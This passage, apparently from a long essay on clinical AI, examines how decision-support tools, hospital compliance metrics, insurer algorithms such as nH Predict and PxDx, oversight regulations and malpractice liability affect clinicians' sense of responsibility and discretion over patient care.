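Zeiser suggests three ways to close the gap. A tool could show users its values so that they can endorse or reject them, let users adjust those values, or describe the facts without making value judgements. Zeiser has doubts about the third, because even a descriptive system can make a decision less attributable to its user.

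In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed physicians in Belgium who complained that AI tends to produce more false alarms in order to avoid missing cancers. Even when a program only marks suspicious areas on a scan and recommends nothing, somebody has to decide how suspicious an area must look before the program marks it. That choice trades missed cancers against unnecessary biopsies. A radiologist who accepts the marks also accepts the trade-off, perhaps without knowing what it is.

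Zeiser's standard is demanding. Doctors also follow guidelines in which a committee has weighed the benefits and harms for them, and few have examined every such choice. Guidelines differ from AI in degree, since a doctor can usually look up the committee's reasons.

### Relief while responsibility stays put

Researchers have asked many clinicians about responsibility, though clinicians rarely talk about moral buffers or attributability. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, researchers in Heidelberg interviewed 17 German trainees in general practice between March and June 2026. All used AI, 15 of them at least several times a week. They mostly used ChatGPT or the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service, usually on their own devices.

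Eleven trainees said that responsibility stays with the doctor, and 14 said that the doctor still makes the decision. They described relief, partly because the model gave them an outside perspective, which could make a decision feel easier even though they remained just as responsible for it. One trainee thought responsibility could be shared only if a manufacturer accepted legal liability for its product.

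There is less evidence that the relief reflects a weakened sense of responsibility. Seven trainees raised the concern that AI could make doctors feel less responsible or hand over their decisions, and the one whom the researchers quote said only that "it could be that you feel less responsible as a doctor".

Loneliness and doubt could explain much of the relief. Eleven trainees said AI made them less uncertain, and nine used it to check an assessment they had already made. One pointed out that a hospital doctor can phone a senior physician, whereas in general practice "you're on your own". Another called general practitioners lone wolves, who are more tempted to accept an answer because they have nobody to discuss it with. For these doctors, AI takes the place of a colleague's second opinion, but ChatGPT doesn't share responsibility for a plan the way a senior physician who agrees with it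 does.

The trainees knew that such reassurance could mislead them. Nine described a false sense of security, and one of them described reduced uncertainty "with such an aftertaste". Three acknowledged that an AI answer had strongly influenced them or nearly had. The trainees thought that direct contact with patients and shared decisions limited the ethical problems of using AI, which is roughly what the theory of physical distance would predict.

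### Tools that add to the burden

The Belgian physicians described added burdens rather than relief. Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed 11 radiologists, urologists and radiation oncologists between October and December 2025, mainly about a planned AI tool that would help doctors read prostate scans and avoid needless biopsies. Seven had already used some form of AI at work. They expected to remain responsible for a system whose design they did not control, and some said supervising it meant extra work. One radiologist said AI did not make reading scans any faster. Another thought that if doctors still had to supervise everything and take responsibility, "then it's not worth the money".

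These physicians felt more burdened, whereas a moral buffer should make people feel less so. Their complaint is closer to what Elish (2019) calls a moral crumple zone, in which a human operator absorbs the blame for an accident as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash. Elish examined accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. Blame tended to fall on the nearest human operator rather than on the automated parts of the system, even though the operator had only limited knowledge of what happened or control over it.

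Some British clinicians also expect to take the blame. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* drew on interviews and focus groups with 40 staff of one NHS trust in the West Midlands. A junior doctor who used AI to read chest X-rays worried that if it wrongly recommended an invasive test, "patients might blame me, not the system". Twenty-eight of the staff thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share it, so at least 11 held both views. They may have thought the doctor should be accountable to the patient, and the company that built the tool accountable to the doctor.

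The junior doctor was predicting blame and may have overestimated it. In Liu and Li's experiment on legal decisions, lay people held a human reviewer less responsible as the AI's share of the work grew. But a doctor who expects all the blame will feel burdened even if the blame never comes.

Laboratory staff made up much of the British sample. Of 28 clinicians, 17 were scientists or technicians, although the article also gives the total as 20. Most laboratory staff work at a distance from patients with or without AI, so under the theory of moral distance we would expect them to show little concern. But one biomedical scientist said staff had found that an AI system was missing certain cell abnormalities in patients from ethnic minorities, and that they then double-checked everything. This is only one anecdote, but in this case physical and cultural distance did not stop staff from noticing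 which patients were at risk.

The German trainees spoke of relief and the Belgian radiologists of burden, perhaps because the tools reached them in different ways. The trainees chose to open a chatbot when they were unsure, and they could ignore its answer without telling anyone. The radiologists felt pressure to adopt software they had not asked for, and expected to have to resolve its false alarms. The two groups also differed in specialty, seniority and country, so the interviews can't show what caused the difference.

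### Fears about tools still to come

For *Exploring doctors' perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer*, Ancillotti, Grauman and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten physicians from six European countries between May 2023 and January 2024. Most of the physicians' answers about AI concerned the future. A French doctor expected that doctors would find it "very difficult to feel as responsible as they are today" once software intervened in the decision. An Italian doctor feared a kind of medicine in which the doctor sits at a computer, enters data and then tells the patient the result.

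The Italian doctor's fear closely matches the user posture, in which the doctor operates the software and passes on its conclusion. It combines two kinds of distance, because the doctor looks at a screen instead of the patient and her part in the decision shrinks to one step in a process. The Italian doctor feared this but had not seen it happen.

A Dutch doctor in the same study thought nobody would be to blame if a well-tested model was wrong for a particular patient, because no model is right every time, but that doctors had a duty to explain this before treatment began. This could be honest talk about uncertainty, since doctors already say similar things about drugs that fail. It could also become a form of moral disengagement if doctors said "no model is perfect" instead of explaining why they had relied on the model for this patient. Another Dutch doctor was stricter, saying that doctors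 have to judge whether the AI is good enough and check that its output is correct.

Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, asked 11 Dutch cardiologists and cardiology fellows about ARGUS, software that would use routine health records to rule out disease in the heart's arteries. Ten thought the clinician should remain fully responsible for the decision. But one cardiologist said this would no longer hold if strict rules dictated one action for a score above 6 and another for a score below it, which would put the cardiologist in a "straitjacket". The cardiologist was describing when a doctor should be held responsible, rather than when a doctor feels responsible, but the condition matches the drone experiment, in which people felt less responsible when the system left them one option.

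Another cardiologist saw no reason to operate the tool personally, since some other professional could order the tests and tick the boxes. Five of the 11 expected residents, general practitioners or others to use it to take over part of the cardiologist's work. This might use expensive specialists more efficiently. It would also involve more people, and according to the theory of bureaucratic distance, each would feel less responsible for a patient the tool wrongly cleared. If that patient had a heart attack months later and went to a different hospital, the people who had relied on the score might never hear of it.

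The cardiologists sounded engaged with their patients. Ten of the 11 stressed that a doctor should talk through the findings, comfort the patient and not follow the algorithm blindly. Four would take a patient's fears into account even if it meant extra tests. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin recommend this kind of attention as a remedy for moral distance. They base it on the ethics of care, which starts from particular people, their circumstances and vulnerabilities instead of general rules. In this case, though, ordering extra tests because of a patient's fears would partly defeat the tool's purpose, which was to spare patients unnecessary scans.

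### Face to face with no power to decide

The clearest case of distance among people who already used AI comes from outside medicine. Lee and colleagues interviewed workers at their workplaces for about 90 minutes and had them demonstrate the systems they used. The bank staff met their customers in person. One said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," although the system had made the decision.

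The problem here was the bankers' lack of control over decisions, not physical distance. Some of the bankers described bankruptcies connected with natural disasters or medical-insurance events, where they thought the decision did not fully reflect the customer's circumstances. But the system gave them few ways to add context or change the result. One recalled that the system approved one customer and refused another in a very similar situation, and that he or she could only apologize to the second. The bankers' frustration suggests that they still cared about their customers but had lost the power to act on that concern, and with it the ability to explain the outcome.

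Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, where a worker answers for an outcome that the AI has partly or fully decided. The physicians they interviewed avoided it because they could overrule the software. Clinicians who lost that power could end up in the same position as the bankers. A doctor might spend half an hour with a patient, understand exactly why the recommendation was wrong, and be unable to do much about it.

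These interviews reflect ordinary work better than questions about a future product, because the workers had used their systems for at least three months and had them open on the screen. Observing a ward for weeks would be better still, because an observer could see whether a nurse walks to the bedside before closing an alert, which the nurse might not remember accurately in an interview.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

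| Study | Clinicians | Date of interviews | AI they discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drogt and colleagues | 11 cardiologists and fellows, Netherlands | September 2020 to May 2021 | A tool not yet in use |
| Ancillotti and colleagues | 10 cancer physicians, six European countries | May 2023 to January 2024 | Mostly imagined tools |
| Koshmanova and colleagues | 11 physicians, Belgium | October to December 2025 | A planned tool, and some already in use |
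| *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* | 17 general-practice trainees, Germany | March to June 2026 | Chatbots and reference tools they used |
| *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* | 20 or 28 clinicians among 40 staff, UK | Not stated | A mixture of established and pilot tools |
| Lee and colleagues | 6 physicians among 16 workers, US | Not stated | Tools they had used for at least three months |

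The interviews are good evidence of what clinicians believe their duty is. Doctors in different countries and specialties, talking about very different tools, mostly said that responsibility remained with them. The interviews are weaker evidence of how clinicians feel. The Belgian interviewers asked who "should be responsible" for an AI-related error, and a physician can answer that from her knowledge of professional rules without saying how responsible she feels. The Heidelberg researchers also warn that trainees may have given answers that made them look good.

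Drogt's article appeared in October 2026, but the interviews ended before ChatGPT existed, so the cardiologists were imagining a score that they would interpret rather than a fluent explanation that might already contain some of the interpretation. Ancillotti's participants were mostly imagining too, so their expectations are evidence of doctors' worries about AI rather than of its effects on them.

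Within these limits, the accounts support a fairly firm conclusion that the burden a clinician feels can change while her formal responsibility stays the same. The burden felt lighter to some of the German trainees and heavier to some of the Belgian radiologists. The samples are too small to show how common either experience is. The researchers also did not follow clinicians over time, so the interviews can't show whether the relief fades or grows into a habit of deferring. A questionnaire that separates ownership from responsibility, such as the one by Fregosi and colleagues, could track this if researchers validated it and gave it to the same clinicians repeatedly.

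### What patients want from the person in charge

Patients have their own reasons for wanting a doctor involved in the decision. Koshmanova and colleagues surveyed 51 men with prostate cancer and interviewed 16 patients. Of the 28 surveyed men who were unsure about AI or unwilling to use it, about half were highly concerned about losing human contact, and nearly as many about who would be accountable. One patient said, "There has to be a physician behind it."

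The patients they interviewed were more willing to accept a mistake by a doctor than one by AI, though they did not necessarily think doctors were more accurate. A doctor was someone they could identify, who could explain what had happened and take responsibility. One patient in Drogt's study thought that doctors should have ultimate responsibility so that they "stay alert" and don't just read out a result and send the bill. On this view, making doctors answer for their decisions helps to prevent moral distance. The Belgian radiologists' accounts suggest that doctors may also resent answering for software they can't change, even if the responsibility keeps them alert.

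Patients and physicians were both divided over whether doctors should mention the AI. One Belgian patient compared the AI to a plumber's tools, which a customer has no reason to ask about. Another wanted to know if it was used, because the doctor's opinion would then be partly the AI's. Some physicians saw disclosure as part of respecting patients, while others feared it would confuse them. A doctor who doesn't mention the AI may spare the patient some anxiety, but if the software shaped her advice, she is presenting the software's priorities as her own, and the patient can't question them.

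### Attention in the consulting room

AI may also affect clinicians' distance from patients by changing where clinicians look and whom they listen to. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, argues that psychologists who use AI during sessions have to divide their attention between the client, the screen and the software's prompts, and so might miss emotional cues or lose track of the client's story. The argument is plausible because the work depends so heavily on listening, but van Zyl presents no new data and draws much of the evidence from other fields.

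An ambient scribe could bring doctors closer to their patients. A doctor who used to type during the consultation can look at the patient while the software records the conversation. Some clinicians interviewed by Guo and colleagues had begun to describe their findings and plans aloud for the scribe to record, so patients may also hear more explanation. One of the German trainees hoped that relief from routine work would let doctors "take care of the patient a little more again". Another thought that AI was sometimes more empathetic than doctors, and that many were too burnt out to listen properly. If exhaustion keeps doctors at a distance, the fall in burnout among scribe users could matter more for patients than the minutes saved.

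How much an AI tool distances a clinician from her patient depends largely on when she has to attend to it. She attends to a scribe mostly after the visit, when she reviews the draft. A program that suggests questions or diagnoses while the patient is talking competes with the patient for her attention. The same product can do both, so clinicians might make more eye contact once they no longer have to type, then lose that gain if the hospital adds live prompts.

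Saved time does not always go to the patient. In the Chinese trial by Tao and colleagues, specialists who received a chatbot's report spent about 30% less time with each patient. The chatbot had already taken a history, so the shorter visit was not necessarily worse. But the patient had less time to mention something the chatbot had not asked about, and the specialist had less time to notice it. A proper test of closeness would compare visits with and without the tool, recording where clinicians look and how often they interrupt, and asking patients to rate the clinicians' empathy.

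Even a clear improvement on those measures would not show who authored the decision. A family doctor can listen warmly and then pass on whatever treatment the software proposed, and a radiologist who never meets the patient can form her own diagnosis and explain it. Closeness to the patient helps authorship by giving the clinician information the software lacks. If the night doctor goes to the bedside, she may find swollen ankles and crackling lungs, which give her a reason to question the fluid.

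## How compliance standards narrow discretion

Once the night doctor has found swollen ankles and crackling lungs, she has a reason to withhold the fluid, but the hospital records what she does. Hospitals and insurers check clinicians against compliance standards, which include protocols, performance metrics, documentation rules and legal duties. These standards can make it personally risky for a clinician to depart from a tool that everyone calls advisory.

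### How advice becomes a norm

A hospital can make a recommendation hard to refuse without ordering anyone to follow it. In a theoretical analysis of clinical AI, Jovanovic argues that assistance becomes "default steering" when following it also fits the hospital's workload, paperwork, liability concerns and limited time. The table continues the invented sepsis case, and its rules and numbers are also invented.

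| Step | What the hospital does | What it means for the night doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Ticks every order in advance | Accepting takes one click |
| Justification | Requires a written reason for each departure | An override takes 40 seconds |
| Counting | Logs overrides under each doctor's name | She overrides 20 of her 25 alerts in one shift |
| Review | Sends department heads a monthly list of doctors who override more than half | She has to explain a rate of 80% |

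Twenty overrides at 40 seconds each take more than 13 minutes of the shift, while accepting the same alerts would take 20 clicks. The doctor may well take those minutes from the bedside examinations that give her grounds to override.

The monthly list could do more damage than the lost time. Suppose only five of the 25 patients had sepsis, and the doctor treated those five and correctly overrode the other 20 alerts. A colleague who accepted 20 of the same alerts, including the five correct ones, would have treated 15 patients for sepsis they didn't have. Only the first doctor would appear on the list. Real alerts can be even less accurate. A doctor who judged every Epic Sepsis Model alert correctly would have overridden nearly nine in ten.

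An override rate means little unless the hospital also knows how often the alerts were right. Software can count overrides instantly, but someone has to review the charts to find out which patients had sepsis, so managers are likely to see the override rate long before they know how accurate the alerts were. The log can still be useful, because if every doctor overrides the same alert, the hospital can fix it or switch it off. Logging narrows discretion when managers treat an override as information about the doctor rather than about the alert.

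The default may be the weakest of the four steps. Few of the Hershey trainees ever opened their sepsis alert's suggested orders, which they were free to ignore. A ready-made order set has little influence on a doctor who can close the window, but much more if she must give a reason for declining it and her department head will see how often she declines.

Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, scores hospitals on a sepsis measure called SEP-1. The score is based on whether staff gave septic patients certain tests, antibiotics and, in the sicker patients, a set volume of fluid within fixed times. Since the 2026 fiscal year, the score has affected what Medicare pays hospitals. SEP-1 allows a doctor to give less fluid to a patient with heart failure if she documents the volume and the reason. The rules preserve her discretion, but a hospital worried about its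 score has a motive to preselect the fluid order for every patient and monitor doctors who deselect it.

### Nurses who doubted the alert

Nurses have less formal authority than doctors to depart from a protocol, and they have given the clearest accounts of acting on alerts they thought were wrong. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis. Beebe was sure that the algorithm had not allowed for his leukaemia. But she understood that hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override, and that she might face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. "I can't know why," she said of such alerts. "I just have to do it." She drew the blood, which put the patient at risk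 of infection, and the test came back negative.

UC Davis described its rules differently. It said that the protocol was recommended rather than required, that nurses who strongly disagreed should use their judgement and contact the physician, and that overriding an algorithm led to discipline only when it blatantly breached standards of care. Both accounts could be sincere, because a policy can allow nurses to disagree while the nurses on the ward believe it doesn't, and their belief determines what happens to the patient. Even by the hospital's account, only nurses who disagreed had to call a doctor.

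Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, did refuse, by his own account in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. An alert flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. A physician with the authority to change the treatment happened to overhear the argument and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The hospital declined to comment on the case. It closely resembles the invented one, except that here a colleague turned the alert, which could not itself compel anyone, into an order.

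National Nurses United, a nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses. Becker's reports that 24% of them, or about 250, said AI had prompted them towards choices on care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those, 17% said they could override the system, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The percentages are a poor guide to nurses in general, because the union campaigns against unregulated AI in hospitals and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. They do suggest that other nurses understood the rules as Beebe did.

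Beebe had formed her own judgement, could give reasons for it, and acted against it, so she did not show automation bias. A log of accepted alerts would not distinguish her from a nurse who had never doubted the software. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, told the *Journal* that newer staff often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Pressure to comply could contribute to that trust. Clinicians quoted in the same report warned that people whom a hospital penalises for overriding the system will come to rely on it more. A nurse has less reason to question the software once she has learned that her doubts change nothing.

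Requiring clinicians to respond to alerts also takes up their attention. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated for Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. But hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate each one, which took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with its care teams. That may be true of each patient's treatment, but the policy still determined which patients the nurses checked next.

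### Staying within 1% of a prediction

Insurance companies have gone furthest in measuring clinicians' decisions against software output. These cases are extreme, and they concern whether an insurer will pay for care, not what a doctor orders. But they have produced the kind of court papers and internal documents that rarely come out of hospitals.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home. The health news outlet STAT investigated how staff used these estimates. Its summary in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* reports that the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's projections, and that employees who strayed from the projections risked losing their jobs. A news report reposted by the AI Incident Database adds that the margin was 3% in 2022 and narrowed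 to 1% in 2023.

In a hypothetical caseload, an algorithm predicts a 20-day stay for each of a case manager's 50 patients, or 1,000 days in total. If she must keep the total within 3% of that prediction, she has 30 extra days to distribute among them. A 1% limit leaves her ten, enough to give one patient another week but not two, unless others went home early.

A naviHealth spokesperson disputed this account in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, saying that the algorithm did not make coverage decisions and that its predictions "are estimates only". The two accounts can be reconciled, because an estimate becomes a standard once a manager grades people on how closely they match it.

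Patients' families are suing UnitedHealth for breach of contract because its plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), ordered the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about post-acute care. The order covers documents from as early as 2017 so that the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after the company began using the nH Predict software. The court also cited a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The software might not have caused the rise, and the court has not ruled on whether it replaced physicians' decisions. Potter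 (2026) noted in September, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, that the case has so far survived a major challenge and forced the company to disclose internal information.

Some employees seem to have felt the conflict sharply. A STAT reporter told the health-costs podcast An Arm and a Leg about a UnitedHealth employee who described a "moral crisis" over using an algorithm to end the stays of people who "can barely walk 20 feet". Like the bank staff in the interviews by Lee and colleagues, this employee still cared about the people affected but could no longer act on that concern. The user posture came from an external target, while the employee's own ethical posture remained intact.

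### Signing in batches

Cigna, another large American insurer, required even less of its doctors. ProPublica reported in 2023 that a system called PxDx checked each claim against the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. The software sent mismatched claims to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled.

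Cigna said it was "incorrect" to suggest that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so they denied nobody care. Patients could still face the bill. Cigna refused to cover one man's $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, partly because he had no previous record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

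Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna had a doctor's signature on each denial, so the lawsuit that followed depended on whether the signature was enough. Cigna's health plans said that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this term because they were the ones using the algorithm. In March 2025, a federal judge in California disagreed. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

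The ruling holds that causing a decision in the thin sense, rather than the thick sense, is not enough. Its reach is limited because the judge was interpreting the wording of particular insurance plans and deciding only whether the case could continue, not what Cigna had done. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna Corporation* (2026), an August filing, the two sides proposed a timetable under which arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would run until March 2027.

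### From the front line to the screen

Political scientists described this kind of struggle over discretion long before hospitals had AI. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) studied teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal with the public on an institution's behalf. These workers have more cases than time, conflicting goals, and situations too varied for any rulebook, so they have to use discretion, and they develop routines to get through the day. Lipsky argued that these routines, added together, become the policy that the public actually receives. He also observed that workers' behaviour drifts towards whatever their managers measure.

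On this view, a doctor's discretion is more than a professional privilege, because the people who write protocols cannot foresee every patient. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a sepsis protocol fits a woman with heart failure. If a rule forbids her doctor to decide, the decision falls to the committee that wrote the protocol, which made it months earlier without knowing about her.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, 2002) traces that transfer in Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials who once assessed people face to face began working through templates on a computer, a stage Bovens and Zouridis called screen-level bureaucracy. In the last stage, system-level bureaucracy, software handles the individual cases, and staff design the system, run it or deal with complaints. Discretion moves to the designers,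 who settle thousands of cases at once when they choose a threshold. The night doctor with her compulsory list of reasons is working at screen level, while Utah's automated prescription renewals come close to system level.

The theory fits medicine imperfectly. Software can fully apply the rules for a student grant, because a student either meets the conditions or doesn't, but no formula yet settles whether a breathless patient can tolerate two litres of fluid. Later researchers also doubted that computers simply take discretion away. Aurélien Buffat, in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government* (2015), argued that the effect depends on the organisation, and that technology can give front-line workers new resources as well as constraints. Managers also see only what goes into the system. A doctor tired of an alert might keep it from firing by not recording a temperature until she has seen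 the patient. She keeps her discretion, but because she uses it in secret, nobody can check her decision or learn from it.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, help explain why institutions want a clinician's signature even when she adds little. They call review records, sign-offs and evidence trails "accountability assets" because they let an organisation defend an AI system's output and assign it to a responsible person. A hospital gets that benefit from a signature whether or not the clinician thought about the case.

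### Rules that demand a human

Legislators and regulators increasingly require human involvement in decisions that use AI. A good test of any such rule is whether Cigna would have satisfied it by having doctors sign claim denials in batches.

| Rule | What it requires | Would a batch signature satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI must design it so that people can oversee it effectively | Not in spirit, but hard to prove |
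| US Food and Drug Administration guidance, January 2026 | To escape regulation as a medical device, software must let clinicians review the basis for its advice | Yes, since it governs software and not the clinician's conduct |
| Medicare's rules for private plans | Coverage decisions must rest on the individual patient's circumstances | No |
| California's SB 1120, in force since 2025 | A licensed professional must decide medical necessity after considering the patient's history | No |
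| Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026 | An insurer's medical director must review each medical denial and use independent judgement | No |
| Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates | Depends on what counts as review |
| Joint Commission guidance, September 2025 | Hospitals should govern and monitor AI, train staff and report problems (voluntary) | Does not address single decisions |

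Among compliance standards, EU law comes closest to addressing the psychology of relying on AI. The European Commission's *Article 14* names automation bias and requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on it too much. They must also be able to understand its limits and disregard or reverse its output. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

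None of these rules apply yet. Under the 2026 amendments, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, the group in which the original Act placed medical devices. Technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management.

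It is also unclear how anyone would check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a screen displays a warning about over-reliance and has a button for rejecting the advice, but can't easily confirm that a tired doctor at 3 a.m. is aware of her own bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the law concentrates on AI suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The night doctor's compulsory reasons and monthly list are part of that context. A supplier could meet all its duties and still sell to a hospital that discourages doctors from disagreeing with the AI.

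The American device guidance interprets a 2016 law that exempts some decision support from regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and are not meant to rely primarily on them. This usefully protects clinicians' opportunity to judge for themselves, but it does not require them to open the explanation. The 2026 version also relaxed the regulator's approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The experiments suggest that people's sense of agency is weakest when they see one option, so this change could make clinicians feel less authorship over their decisions, even when the single option is right.

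The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, wrote its guidance for institutions with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. A hospital that follows the guidance should know whether its sepsis alert works, which would greatly help the doctor who receives the alert. But the hospital could still keep complete records of its policies and staff training without finding out whether any clinicians feel able to reject the AI's advice.

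The rules that plainly require judgement mostly concern insurers' denials, where a person's interest in a careful review is obvious and the scandals were public. Medicare has told its private plans that an algorithm may assist a decision, but that it is illegal to base the decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history and clinical notes. Regulators often lack the information they need to enforce this. Blumenthal (2025), writing to UnitedHealthcare as the senior Democrat on a Senate investigations subcommittee, complained that the government had declined to adopt proposed "guardrails" on insurers' use of AI and wider reporting of denials, which left the public with little more than the companies' promises. The subcommittee's investigation had found signs that insurers' staff might have been under pressure to follow machine-generated recommendations, although the companies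 said that AI never made the final decision.

Even a rule about judgement has to be enforced largely through records, which can more easily show that a doctor didn't use judgement than that she did. Nobody can assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so Cigna's own timings are strong evidence against a real review. But if each doctor had left every file open for three minutes, the records would have looked acceptable whether or not the doctor was reading. To learn more, an auditor would have to ask the doctor for her reasons in a sample of cases and check whether they related to the patient.

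### When variation is the danger

The best argument for compliance standards is that doctors' freedom to differ can hurt patients. If one doctor gives antibiotics for sepsis within an hour and another waits for four, a patient's chances may depend on who is on duty. Britain's National Health Service explicitly gave this reason for adopting AI in its 2019 plan, which called for decision support to help clinicians apply best practice and "eliminate unwarranted variation" (quoted in Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025, *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*). Discretion also leaves room for prejudice and favouritism, as Lipsky acknowledged of the officials he studied.

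Evidence from sepsis care gives this argument some support but also shows its limits. New York State began requiring hospitals to follow sepsis protocols in 2013. Christopher Seymour and colleagues (2017), in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, analysed 49,331 patients at 149 of its hospitals. Each hour's delay in completing the required first steps was associated with 4% higher odds of death in hospital, as was each hour's delay in giving antibiotics. They found no significant link between death and delay in completing the large volume of intravenous fluid. The study was observational, so sicker or more complicated patients could account for part of the pattern. Still, it gives a hospital much better grounds for pressing the night doctor about the antibiotic than about the fluid, although her pre-ticked order set treats the two alike.

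"Unwarranted" is the important word in the NHS plan. The data show the same variation whether a doctor withholds fluid because she distrusts protocols or because her patient has heart failure, so only her reason can distinguish the two cases. This supports making clinicians explain their overrides, provided that someone with clinical knowledge reads the explanations. If the hospital only counts them, it will press doctors equally hard to conform in both cases, and the patient with heart failure will be harmed.

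### Pressure that came before AI

Some doctors think AI is being blamed for an older problem. GMJ News' *AI in Medicine* (2026) summarises the physician Frances Mei Hardin's argument that AI reflects existing constraints, since insurance mandates, administrative burden and productivity metrics had been eroding clinical judgement for years. Much of the evidence supports Hardin. The hospital that texted its physicians every week about their sepsis compliance was doing so in 2012. Cigna adopted its batch system more than a decade before ProPublica exposed it, and that system matched codes against a list, which requires no machine learning.

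Software makes it cheaper to apply a standard to everyone. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial by hand could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so for cheap tests Cigna had found it simpler to pay. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. The company expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid without review, and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Doctors had had discretion over ordering the test because reviewing those claims by hand would have cost more than it saved.

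A hospital department head who wanted to compare doctors' orders with a protocol once had to pull and read charts, and could manage only a sample. A record system that makes the recommendation, receives the order and drafts the note can compare all three for every patient with almost no extra work. The small departures that doctors used to make without explanation, such as halving a dose for a frail patient or putting off a test until morning, would then appear in the figures alongside the large ones.

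## How malpractice liability rewards agreement with AI

The records that let a department head compare doctors can also become evidence in court. Suppose the night doctor withholds the fluid because her patient has heart failure, and the patient dies of sepsis. The family's lawyer can show that the software recommended fluid and the minute at which the doctor removed the order. If she had signed the full order set and the fluid had killed the patient, the same records would show that she followed her hospital's recommendation. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people would judge her less harshly for following the recommendation, although withholding the fluid took more thought.

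### The standard of care

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Courts judge the breach against the standard of care, which they used to define mainly by custom, meaning what other doctors normally do. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane et al., 2026) explains that both countries have moved towards asking what a competent physician would do in the circumstances.

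Sánchez points out that using AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. For now, a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that once a tool is accurate and widely used, a doctor could be negligent for ignoring it.

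In American trials, lay jurors usually decide whether the doctor met the standard of care, after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts appoint independent experts, whose opinions are often decisive. Most American claims settle before trial, but the parties negotiate based on what they expect a jury would decide, so jurors' attitudes affect settlements too.

### Four models of liability

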